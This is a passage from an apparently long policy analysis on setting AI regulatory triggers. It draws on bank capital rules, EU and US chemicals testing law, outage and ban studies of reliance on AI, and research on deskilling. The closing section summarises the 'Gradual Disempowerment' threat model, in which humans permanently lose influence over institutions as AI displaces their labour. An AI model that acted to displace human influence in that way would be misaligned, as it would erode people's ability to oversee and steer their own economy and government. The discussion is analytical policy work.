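Discretion also makes delay easier, as it did with the UK's technology suppliers. Raising capital requirements in a boom is unpopular with banks, borrowers and often governments. A published guide helps because the authority then has to explain why it is ignoring a warning.

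### Borrowing the design for AI

Some of these features would be easy to copy. Steps would let the Digital Services Act impose lighter duties on Roblox than on YouTube. Averaging is already common in user counts, where window dressing is less of a threat. A bank can close derivatives in December and reopen them in January, but a chatbot company that turned away a tenth of its users for two weeks couldn't expect all of them to return. Window dressing is also less of a threat with training compute, because a developer cannot undo operations it has already carried out.

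Relative scores would be useful for deciding which AI companies deserve the most attention, but less useful for early duties, because a company's share of all AI use depends on its rivals' figures. Banks face the same difficulty, so the Basel Committee publishes the worldwide totals each year to let them work out how their actions affect their scores.

A system-wide gauge could cover harms that come from AI use as a whole, and economy-wide indicators might supply the figures. Finding a duty for the gauge to trigger is harder. Banks of any size can each hold extra capital equal to 1% of their risk-weighted assets, but testing a model for political slant can't be shared out among firms in that way. Keeping spare computing capacity for outages, or paying a levy towards monitoring, would be easier to share out.

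Banking authorities also started with better records. Banks already kept audited balance sheets for investors and supervisors, which contained many of the figures used to calculate the score. The Basel Committee uses data that national authorities have validated. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish all thirteen indicators, so outsiders can check the calculation.

Banks' loans, derivatives and deposits can all be measured in money, but AI regulators would have to combine different units, such as users, hours of use and contracts with hospitals or banks. The scoring method partly solves this by converting each measure into a share before averaging. A company with 30% of users, 10% of hours and 50% of hospital contracts would score 30% if all three counted equally. Equal weights would be a judgment, as they are for banks. If hospital contracts counted for half the score and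 the other two measures for a quarter each, the same company would score 35%.

The bank rules also depend on supervisors who examine the same firms year after year and can correct a formula when firms learn to exploit it. In 2021, the Basel Committee replaced its three-yearly review of the scoring method with continuous monitoring (*G-SIB assessment methodology review process*, 2021). When it set the thresholds for the credit gap, it could test them against decades of data and dozens of banking crises. AI regulators have no comparable record of crises caused by dependence on AI, so they could not yet say what level of a similar gauge should count as a warning.

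## Chemicals law: duties that grow with production volume

Chemicals regulators have also had to act without a record of past harm. In 1990, American companies made or imported at least a million pounds each of about 2,800 chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2006) that 43% of them had no public data on basic hazards and only about 7% had a full set of basic tests. If regulators had waited for evidence of harm, most of these chemicals might never have been tested. EU and US law can therefore require companies to test a substance partly because they make a lot of it.

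### Four tonnage bands in the EU

The EU's main chemicals law is *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, which stands for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its properties and uses.

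The minimum data a company must provide depend on its yearly tonnage. When the company reaches a new tonnage band, it must meet that band's requirements as well as the earlier ones, according to reachonline.eu's *Guidance Note on Fulfilling the Requirements of Annexes VI to XI*.

| Tonnes a year | Main requirements added |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Physical properties such as melting point; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; mutations in bacteria; short-term harm to water fleas and algae; biodegradation |
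| 10–100 | Mutations in mammalian cells; effects of repeated doses over 28 days; a first screening for reproductive harm; short-term harm to fish; a chemical safety report |
| 100–1,000 | Effects of repeated doses over 90 days; harm to unborn young; long-term harm to fish and water fleas; build-up in fish; harm to soil organisms |
| 1,000 or more | A fuller study of reproduction; harm to unborn young in a second species; long-term harm to soil and sediment organisms; sometimes a cancer study |

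The law requires the cheaper tests first, and requires the long animal studies only for substances made in large amounts. In the top two bands, the company must propose its tests before carrying them out and may test on vertebrates only as a last resort.

Known or suspected hazards can bring duties at lower volumes. In the lowest band, reachonline.eu's *Annex VII* requires the full set of data for an older substance if it probably causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or if it persists and builds up in living things. A milder predicted hazard is enough if the substance also has dispersive uses, especially in consumer products. Other older substances in this band need only data on their physical and chemical properties.

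Suppose two companies each make five tonnes of an older substance that probably irritates the skin. One substance goes into a household cleaner, while the other stays inside sealed industrial equipment. Only the maker of the cleaning ingredient needs the full set of data, but the other maker would need it too if its substance probably caused cancer.

The deadlines for registering older substances followed the same pattern. Companies generally had until 2010 to register substances they made in amounts of 1,000 tonnes or more, until 2013 for 100 tonnes and until 2018 for one tonne. For substances already known to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, the 2010 deadline applied from one tonne. Companies also need permission to use substances on REACH's authorisation list, whatever the tonnage. Even at low volumes, a company can't ignore a danger it already knows about. ECHA's *Steps to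 gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) reminds companies to submit all the relevant information they have, including anything beyond the required minimum.

### Staying below a band

Because REACH counts each company's tonnage separately, a substance can be common even though nobody has to register it. If ten importers each bring in 0.9 tonnes, nine tonnes enter the EU without a registration. A company that makes 10.5 tonnes could avoid the second band by cutting production to 9.9 tonnes, or by letting a sister company supply part of the market.

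It is unclear how often companies do this. Cutting back at the end of December, as banks do, would not work, because REACH counts everything a company makes or imports during the year. To stay in a lower band, the company has to make or import less of the substance, although the total on the market may stay the same if another company makes up the difference.

American regulators add up the production and imports of all companies, so companies can't stay under the threshold by splitting volume among themselves. But the usual threshold is a million pounds (about 450 tonnes), far above the EU's one tonne.

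### Two grounds for ordering tests in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA two grounds for requiring tests. Under section 4, as it stood before Congress amended the law in 2016, the agency had to find either that:

- a substance may present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, or
- companies make it in substantial quantities, and either substantial quantities enter the environment or there is significant or substantial human exposure.

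On either ground, the EPA also had to find that existing data were insufficient to predict the substance's effects and that testing was needed to fill the gap.

The first ground requires some evidence of danger, though not much. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the EPA needs a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting an unreasonable risk, according to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1988). The second ground requires no such evidence. Members of Congress who negotiated the law's final text wrote that some situations call for testing even when nothing suggests that a substance is hazardous.

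Like the EU, the EPA considers both production volume and hazard when deciding how to review new chemicals, and a serious hazard can outweigh a low volume. In 1995, it made companies eligible for an exemption from the usual review if they produced 10,000 kilograms or less of a new substance a year. In December 2024, it excluded PFAS, a family of very long-lasting chemicals, from this exemption.

### The cumene case

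Cumene is a liquid that companies use to make the industrial chemicals phenol and acetone. In 1985, the EPA proposed to require tests of cumene based on both possible unreasonable risk and exposure. The industry then submitted test results that weakened the evidence that cumene caused mutations or cancer. The EPA dropped its claim of a possible unreasonable risk, but in 1988 it ordered other tests based on exposure alone.

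The Chemical Manufacturers Association and five companies sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The federal appeals court ruling *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Fifth Circuit, 1990) describes a dispute about what exposure means. The EPA estimated that factories released three million pounds of cumene into the air each year, while the industry estimated 844,000 pounds. About 13.5 million people lived near the plants, but most of them could have breathed in only traces. Even inside the plants, where 700 to 800 people worked with cumene, an industry survey found less than one part per million in all but 35 of 1,487 air samples, compared with a legal workplace limit of 50 parts per million. The EPA considered the survey unreliable.

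The association argued that an amount should count as "substantial" only if it could realistically do harm, assuming that the chemical was highly toxic. The court found this plausible but did not think the law required it. The law already linked testing to harm, because the EPA could not order tests if it could predict from existing data that a substance was safe. The court also accepted the estimate of three million pounds as reasonable.

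But the EPA had never explained how it decided whether an amount was substantial. In 1981, it called strict numerical definitions "neither feasible nor desirable" at that stage and promised to decide case by case until it had more experience. Nine years later, it had still published no standard. Its lawyers told the court that "substantial" exposure referred to the number of people exposed and "significant" exposure to the amount each person received. The court refused to rely on a definition that the agency had not used when it made the rule. It sent the case back to the EPA for an explanation but left the rule in force, partly because companies had probably finished the first tests.

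### The criteria of 1993

The EPA responded on 14 May 1993 by publishing a policy in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The agency's *TSCA Section 4 Test Rules* summarises the criteria, and a 2011 Federal Register notice, *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Third Group of Chemicals*, restates those for production and human exposure. A substance must meet the production criterion and at least one of the others. The last column applies the criteria to the figures from the cumene case.

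| Finding | Criterion | Cumene |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial production | 1 million pounds a year, including imports | Met, with 3.3 billion pounds |
| Substantial release | 1 million pounds, or 10% of production | Met on the EPA's estimate, but not on the industry's |
| Substantial exposure of workers | 1,000 people | Not met, with 700 to 800 |
| Substantial exposure of consumers | 10,000 people | No figure in the ruling |
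| Substantial exposure of the general population | 100,000 people | Met, if living near a plant counts |
| Significant human exposure | Decided case by case | Open |

The threshold is lowest for workers, higher for consumers and highest for the general population. This makes sense if people who work with a chemical usually receive more of it, for longer, than people who live near a factory. The criteria therefore partly reflect how heavily people are exposed, although the EPA only has to count the people exposed.

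The new criteria allowed the agency to use the exposure ground again. Two months later, EPA (1993) ordered tests of ten volatile substances for nervous system damage, citing their production and exposure to them.

The process was still slow with numerical criteria, because the EPA had to make all the findings for each chemical and go through a full rulemaking. In December 2000, it proposed basic tests for 37 high-volume chemicals, but the final rule, issued in March 2006, covered 17. Companies had volunteered data on some of the others, and newer production figures had also changed the list. Under a voluntary programme that began in 1998, companies took responsibility for providing data on more than 2,200 chemicals. The EPA had warned that it might order tests on the rest, so the exposure ground may have achieved more as a threat than through the rules.

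### How well volume predicts exposure

A volume threshold can limit a rule to a small share of chemicals while still covering most production. The EPA calculated that chemicals produced at more than a million pounds a year made up only about 11% of the substances on its inventory but 95% of total production.

Production is a much weaker guide to how many people are exposed to a particular chemical. Cumene was one of the fifty most-produced chemicals in the United States, but companies turned about 99% of what stayed in the country into phenol and acetone. The EPA estimated that less than a thousandth of production escaped into the air. A solvent in household paint might expose far more people even if companies produced only a tiny fraction as much of it. REACH partly allows for this by requiring less data for substances that companies use up in making other chemicals under strictly controlled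 conditions.

Four chemicals in the EPA's 2011 rule had annual production of between 1 and 10 million pounds and appeared in a national survey of workplaces. The survey estimated that 2,843, 9,386, 41,153 and 64,227 workers were exposed to them. The highest figure is about 23 times the lowest, although production differed by at most a factor of ten. Cumene's production was at least 330 times that of any of the four, but the EPA counted fewer than a thousand workers exposed to it. These comparisons are crude, because the survey dates from 1980 to 1983, the production figures for the four chemicals are more than twenty years newer, and the EPA counted cumene workers separately.

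The age of the survey also shows how hard exposure is to measure. Inspectors visited 4,490 workplaces, and the EPA was still using their results nearly thirty years later. It reasoned that worker exposure had probably not fallen, because production of these chemicals had not fallen since 1986. Using volume to track the same chemical over time is safer than using it to compare different chemicals, because a change in volume is a reasonable sign of a change in exposure if companies use the substance in much the same way as before.

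Governments disagree about whether volume alone is enough. Members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, agreed that production of 1,000 tonnes a year in any one of them was enough to justify basic tests. The EPA replied that American law also required evidence of exposure or release. That extra requirement can change the result. The agency dropped 12 of the 29 chemicals proposed for the 2011 rule because newer data indicated that production, human exposure or release was no longer substantial.

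### From tonnes to users

A regulator could apply the exposure ground to AI by requiring the provider of a popular assistant to test it for political slant before anyone had shown that it was slanted. The reason would be that many people use the assistant and nobody knows enough about its effects. If good independent studies already existed, the duty could lapse, as it does for a chemical with sufficient data.

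A crude measure is best used to trigger fairly light duties, as Heim and Koessler argue for training compute. The EPA estimated that the cumene tests would cost between $800,000 and $1.16 million, while the industry put the cost at about $1.9 million. If cumene turned out to be harmless, the cost of testing would be the main loss.

The units are less alike. A tonne of cumene is the same amount in every country and every year, and companies weigh what they sell anyway, whereas the number of AI users depends on how each law defines a user. But the number of users would be more relevant to regulators than tonnage is, because it is closer to exposure. Anyone who uses an assistant has received its answers, while a tonne of cumene may never leave the plant.

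AI rules could also set separate thresholds for different groups, as the EPA does for workers, consumers and the general population. A law might require tests once a service reaches any one of three thresholds: 10 million monthly users, 25,000 people who use it for more than two hours a day, or 1,000 hospital staff who need it to treat patients. The slanted assistant would meet the first, a companion app with 80,000 devoted users might meet the second, and the service that sorts emergency patients would meet the third.

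The tests would go out of date much faster than those for chemicals. Cumene's toxicity does not change, so one good study can serve every manufacturer for decades. An assistant's slant can change with the next update, so its provider would have to repeat the tests after major changes, as China requires for companion apps. The REACH approach, in which a company's own volume triggers the duty, would suit such a product better than the American one, under which the EPA took more than five years to finish its 2006 rule.

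## What outages, bans and lost skills reveal about reliance

A law that sets a threshold at 1,000 hospital staff who need an AI service requires some way to find out who needs it. Usage records aren't enough, because two nurses may each open the same program forty times a shift when only one of them could manage without it. The most direct test is to see what happens when the service stops.

A withdrawal measure expresses the result as a share of normal output:

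Withdrawal loss = (output with AI − output without AI) ÷ output with AI

Output can be anything that matters, such as insurance claims processed or patients seen within an hour. Suppose two insurers each have 200 staff who use the same AI model for four hours a day, with these invented figures:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of AI use per day | 800 | 800 |
| Claims per day before it had AI | 700 | 700 |
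| Claims per day with AI | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims on a day when the AI fails | 680 | 250 |
| Withdrawal loss | 32% | 75% |
| Change from the level before AI | −3% | −64% |

Insurer A kept its old software, and its staff practise with it once a month. Insurer B cancelled the licence and let most of its experienced assessors go. A trigger based on users or hours would treat the two firms alike.

Of the 320 claims that insurer A loses, 300 are extra claims that AI made possible, so the outage returns the firm to roughly its output before AI. Insurer B also loses 450 claims a day that it could once process without AI. Comparing output during the outage with output before AI therefore comes closer to measuring lost ability than the withdrawal loss does, because the withdrawal loss also reflects how useful the AI is.

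The harm from an outage depends on how long it lasts and whether the work can wait. If insurer A's staff catch up the next day, a one-day outage costs little more than some overtime, but emergency patients can't wait that long.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns and allowed it back in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences.

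Overall, the ban had no significant effect on whether Italian users produced code or on how much of it project owners accepted. But Italian users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%.

Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, produced more without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days, though the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Their study can't rule out that ChatGPT was just a distraction. Either way, the withdrawal loss for these users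 was negative, which a count of users or hours would not have shown.

The ban was an imperfect test of reliance on AI. GitHub Copilot, a tool built for writing code, stayed available, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard. Searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped in the days after the ban. The study therefore measured the effect of losing one product on people who could switch to others or get around the ban.

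The stock market seemed to react much more strongly. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis studied the ban with colleagues in Singapore. According to the university, shares of Italian firms in the industries most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than similar European shares during the month. New and small firms did about 7% worse than large, established ones. The researchers concluded that such firms gain most from generative AI because it narrows bigger rivals' information advantage.

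But a share price reflects expected profits over many years. If a firm is worth 15 years of profits, losing all its profit for one month would reduce its value by less than 0.6%. A fall of 8.7% equals about 16 months of profits. Investors must have feared a much longer ban or further regulation, or else something unrelated to ChatGPT also lowered these shares. The fall is better evidence of what investors expected from AI than of how badly firms coped without it.

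Both studies cover the first months of mass use. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users worldwide in November 2023, while its search feature alone now has 185.6 million monthly users in the EU. Models have also become far better at programming, so a ban today could have different effects on the same people.

### Trading when ChatGPT is down

Outages are useful to researchers because they are sudden and nobody times them to suit the people affected. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading falls significantly when ChatGPT is down. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, an article from the university where two of the three researchers work, reports a fall of roughly 6% of average volume on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023.

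The fall was larger for companies that had just released news and for those with many short-term institutional investors. We would expect this if traders were using ChatGPT to digest the news, and it is harder to explain by coincidence. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found a similar pattern among small investors, whose trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. A placebo test, which should find no effect if outages are the real cause, found no significant effect.

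A 6% fall in trading doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost 6%, since an investor who buys at two o'clock instead of noon may lose nothing. The average also doesn't show whether the traders behind 6% of trading stopped completely or most traders did slightly less. A regulator would worry more if some traders stopped completely and had no other way to work.

In an earlier working paper, Cheng and colleagues used changes in the trading of each company's shares during outages to estimate how heavily its investors rely on AI. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also builds a company-level measure of exposure from outages. Regulators could use the same method to compare payment delays or hospital waiting times during outages and at normal times. AI companies already publish the times of many outages on their status pages, so regulators wouldn't have to switch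 off any AI systems to make the comparison. The main drawback is that outages are usually short, and a hospital that copes for half an hour may not cope for two days.

Cheng told Lee in 2026 that fears of one AI tool's failure shutting down the market are unwarranted, because big financial institutions use several tools and can switch to another. Switching helps only if the other tools still work.

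### Three chatbots fail on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at about the same time. The table is based on Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), which drew on the companies' statements.

| Company | Services affected | Company's explanation | Timing (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | Routing error | About 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with more errors later |
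| Anthropic | Claude's website, its API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | Infrastructure issue | Over by 9:16 a.m. |
| SpaceXAI | Grok on the web, on mobile and on X, and its API | Outage at its computing centre in Memphis | Up to about three and a half hours |

Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage when Walker wrote. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nevertheless lists Gemini among the services whose companies confirmed disruptions. A regulator would need better records than that to decide which suppliers had failed.

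SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which suggests that its failure affected other companies. But Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they were a coincidence or came from an unseen shared dependency.

Whether suppliers fail independently or together matters a great deal to anyone who plans to switch between them. Suppose three suppliers are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are down at once for one millionth of the time, or about 30 seconds a year. If they also share a data centre that fails 0.1% of the time and all three go down when it does, they are down at once for nearly nine hours a year, about a thousand times longer. A customer who looked only at each supplier's own record would see almost no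 change.

Switching to another model works when only one service fails. During an earlier ChatGPT outage, Gemini and Claude had small rises in traffic and mostly stayed stable, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*. But Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching helps little when several services fail together.

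The earlier studies measured the loss of one service while others were running, so they may understate the loss when several fail at once. A bank that can move from ChatGPT to Claude in five minutes has a low withdrawal loss if ChatGPT fails alone, but perhaps a very high one on a morning like 3 September. DORA's replacement test has the same limitation. It measures how hard each supplier is to replace on its own, so five suppliers could all pass as replaceable even if they failed together. To account for this, regulators would have to assess what happens when every supplier that shares a data centre or network goes down at once.

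The outages could also provide newer evidence. ChatGPT failed at 10:43 a.m. in New York, while the stock exchange was open, so researchers could repeat Cheng and colleagues' comparison for a morning when traders had fewer alternatives.

### Losing help that people expected

Losing expected AI help may leave people worse off than never expecting it. In 2026, researchers at an American university gave 71 students timed verbal, mathematical and writing tasks. They randomly assigned each student to work without AI, to work with ChatGPT, or to be promised ChatGPT and then face a staged technical fault. In preliminary results, students who lost the promised help wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected it.

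The researchers then let everyone revise their answers with an AI model that was presented as advanced but gave wrong answers. Students who had lost access earlier were more likely to accept its wrong answers. An outage could therefore cause further mistakes after the service returns, and a measure that stops when the outage ends would miss them.

The size of these effects is very uncertain because each group had only about 24 students. The session was too short for the students to lose skills, so the most likely explanation is that they had planned their work around help they didn't get. People who have used AI every day for years may react more strongly, or may have learned to keep a backup plan.

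### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Skills can also fade slowly while the AI is working well. In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

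The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
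| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The fall remained significant after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the fall, these doctors resembled insurer B, because they did worse without AI than they had before they used it.

Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* reports the third figure, which complicates that reading. Doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before it was introduced, although randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection. The doctors' skills might have declined so much that the tool couldn't make up for the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case detection would have fallen with or without AI.

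*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in this study and lists the patient mix, the season and longer-term trends as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone. The doctors may also have been more tired or hurried in the later period, from which the study includes 1,382 examinations, 74% more than from the earlier one.

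It is also unclear whether patients came to harm. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. They found eight cancers in the 648 later examinations and six in the 795 earlier ones. Replying to letters about the study, three of the researchers described it as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

A Norwegian trial has since tested the idea more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

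| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients and doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, then returned to about their starting level. An observational study at a single centre from 2021 to 2023 also found no evidence of lost skills.

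The Norwegian result weakens the Polish one but does not overturn it. The two studies used different AI products and measured different outcomes. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows for a fall of about 5 percentage points, and three of the less experienced doctors performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each after the tool was removed. The experienced doctors also had no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it much. On present evidence, lasting harm to doctors' skills is possible but unproven. Neither study covers doctors who trained with AI from the start and so have no earlier skill to lose.

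### What companies put in their annual reports

Withdrawal studies are slow and depend on an outage, a ban or a hospital willing to take part. Annual reports are much easier to study, because listed companies must publish them and a language model can read thousands. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 British listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

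Few of these reports would help a regulator measure reliance. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports disclosed AI risk in a way Jaworski and Sutton class as substantive, by describing a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Just 19.2% mentioned an AI supplier. Microsoft appeared in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38, but some companies that depend on these suppliers will have left them out.

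Differences in how often company reports mention AI risk reflect reporting rules as well as AI use. On London's main market, 57.8% of the 2025 reports mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, a market for smaller companies with lighter rules. Among companies that run data infrastructure, 18 of 20 reports did not mention AI risk, although more than half described using AI. A trigger based on these mentions would cover companies that are careful about disclosure but miss some whose operations could be stopped by an outage.

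Jaworski and Sutton state the main limitation: "Disclosure is not exposure". Only seven reports contained passages that the model classified as describing actual harm from AI, and some of those were false positives. The researchers think the low count almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents rather than how often incidents happen.

American companies' filings show more clearly how deeply they use AI. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, had a language model score the yearly filings of 510 large American companies from 1 (no current use mentioned) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). A score of 4 means AI is in production with expected financial results. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. In 2022, only 5% scored 4 or 5. The industry averages correlate fairly well with a Census Bureau survey (0.76) and with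 data on business spending on AI (0.87 in 2025).

But the scale measures how important AI is to a company's strategy and finances, which can differ from the effect of losing that AI. The payments company Fiserv scored 3 for 2024 because its filing described AI in customer service, analytics and fraud prevention without stressing financial results. FedEx scored 4, partly for efficiency gains and tests of driverless vehicles. Losing fraud prevention might do more immediate damage than losing a vehicle still in testing. The two insurers could also file identical reports and receive the same score, since neither would have to mention old software or monthly practice.

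Regulators could improve these reports by also requiring companies to state which essential services would stop without AI, how long they could keep those services going by other means, and when they last tested this. The test date would be the hardest to fudge, because a company either ran a test that day or did not. Even then, the reports would be annual and would omit the many hospitals and public agencies that don't publish them. They would be more useful for choosing which organizations to test than for deciding which have a duty.

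### Switching AI off on purpose

Hospitals test their backup generators, and bank supervisors run stress tests, without waiting for a crisis. A planned withdrawal test would likewise check how well people work without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a response to the Polish study, proposed that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule routine work or simulations with the AI off. The Polish centres and the Norwegian trial show that hospitals can do this in ordinary practice, at least when doctors can work safely without the tool.

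If such a test were a legal trigger, it would have to be limited to some organisations, since nobody could test every one that uses AI. Contract registers or the Financial Stability Board's indicators could identify institutions that use AI for essential work. Those that did badly on the test would then take on duties such as keeping a second supplier, training staff in the old procedure and repeating the test every year. If many customers of one supplier did badly, the authorities could designate the supplier too.

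The choice of baseline would determine which firms are covered. Suppose a law applies to firms whose output without AI is more than 25% below the baseline. If the baseline is output with AI, both insurers would qualify, although insurer A has kept nearly all its old ability and loses mainly what AI had added. If the baseline is output before AI, only insurer B would qualify. The second rule avoids penalising a firm for using a very productive tool, but it can't be applied to firms that have never worked without AI, and old figures become less relevant as a business grows. For essential services, a fixed minimum would be better. For example, the law could require a hospital to show that, without AI, every patient with a suspected stroke would still see a doctor within ten minutes.

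Firms would prepare for a test they knew about, as banks do before the end of the year. Insurer B could hire 50 temporary assessors for the day and dismiss them afterwards. A surprise test would prevent this and be more like a real outage, which people may handle worse than a planned one. But if the insurer keeps its old software running because a test could come at any time, the rule has achieved its purpose.

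Small institutions would find it harder to tell a real effect from chance. To have an 80% probability of noticing a fall in adenoma detection from 30% to 25%, a hospital would need about 1,250 examinations with AI and as many without. A clinic that performs 600 a year would need more than four years. Regulators could pool results from many clinics, but that would show the tool's overall effect, not which clinic was doing worse. Tests work better where the effect is large and quick, as when a payment system stops or a queue of patients grows within the hour.

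Where a real test would endanger patients, staff could work through invented cases, though the results would be less convincing because staff would know that nothing is at stake. A short test may also miss problems that appear only after several days, when tired staff start to make mistakes or a backlog becomes unmanageable.

Withdrawal tests would not help with the slanted assistant, whose users might work just as well without it.

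Testing institutions one at a time could also give false comfort, because many hospitals might count on the same agency for spare nurses. Asking banks one by one under DORA has the same problem. Regulators would have to test many hospitals on the same day, or at least check whether their backup plans rely on the same people and suppliers.

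## Harms with no single responsible firm: economy-wide indicators

Even a test that covers many hospitals at once results in duties for particular hospitals or suppliers. The hardest objection to exposure-based triggers is that some diffuse harms come from AI use as a whole, and every firm that contributes to them may stay below its threshold while the total keeps growing.

For example, a country's law might impose duties on any provider whose AI systems do the work of more than 1% of the workforce. Ten providers of equal size sell systems to employers there, and each provider's systems do the work of 0.5%. Three years later, each provider's share is 0.9%. The total has risen from 5% to 9%, but the law still covers none of the ten.

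Lawmakers could impose duties on all ten providers by lowering the threshold to 0.4%, or by adding up the providers' figures, as the EPA does for chemical production. But it is unclear what any of them could do. If one withdrew its product and four-fifths of its customers moved to the other nine, the total would fall only from 9% to about 8.8%. Unlike a political slant, which a company can remove from its own assistant, unemployment caused by ten companies together is not something one of them can undo. Röttger and colleagues leave such joint effects out of their study.

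Testing models before release doesn't solve the problem either. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, examine what a developer can miss by studying a model on its own. Other people can later make the model more capable by giving it more computing power, better tools or restricted data. A developer also cannot predict from a single model the effects that appear only when many people and firms use AI, such as a widely shared flaw or a cascade of failures among AI agents in connected markets.

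Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, would keep model testing but add rules for whole companies and for AI agents. Company-level rules would help if one firm's model dominated the market, but with ten equal providers these rules would have the same problem as a user threshold, because each company would account for only a tenth of the effect.

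### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme harm of this kind. It argues that humanity could permanently lose influence over its economy, culture and governments without any AI system seizing power.

The argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people today. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people's labor and cooperation. Companies need workers and pay them, so workers have money to spend on what they want. Governments that rely on taxes need a productive and fairly cooperative population, and officials with a conscience can obstruct a bad policy.

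If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, companies and governments need people less, and those that keep people in their old roles fall behind those that don't. People's deliberate ways of exerting influence also weaken, since a strike achieves little if AI can replace the strikers. Problems in one institution then spread to others. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government funded by AI profits can ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich states do.

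In the milder version of this future, people remain well off but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the severe version, AI operations outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs. GDP could grow quickly in both cases, so Kulveit and colleagues propose other indicators:

| | Proposed indicators | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP; share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes; AI spending without human supervision | Only labour's share has a long official record |
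| Culture | Share of popular content that AI mostly creates; number and depth of people's relationships with AI; AI's ability to persuade people and create ideologies | Many works have both human and AI contributions |
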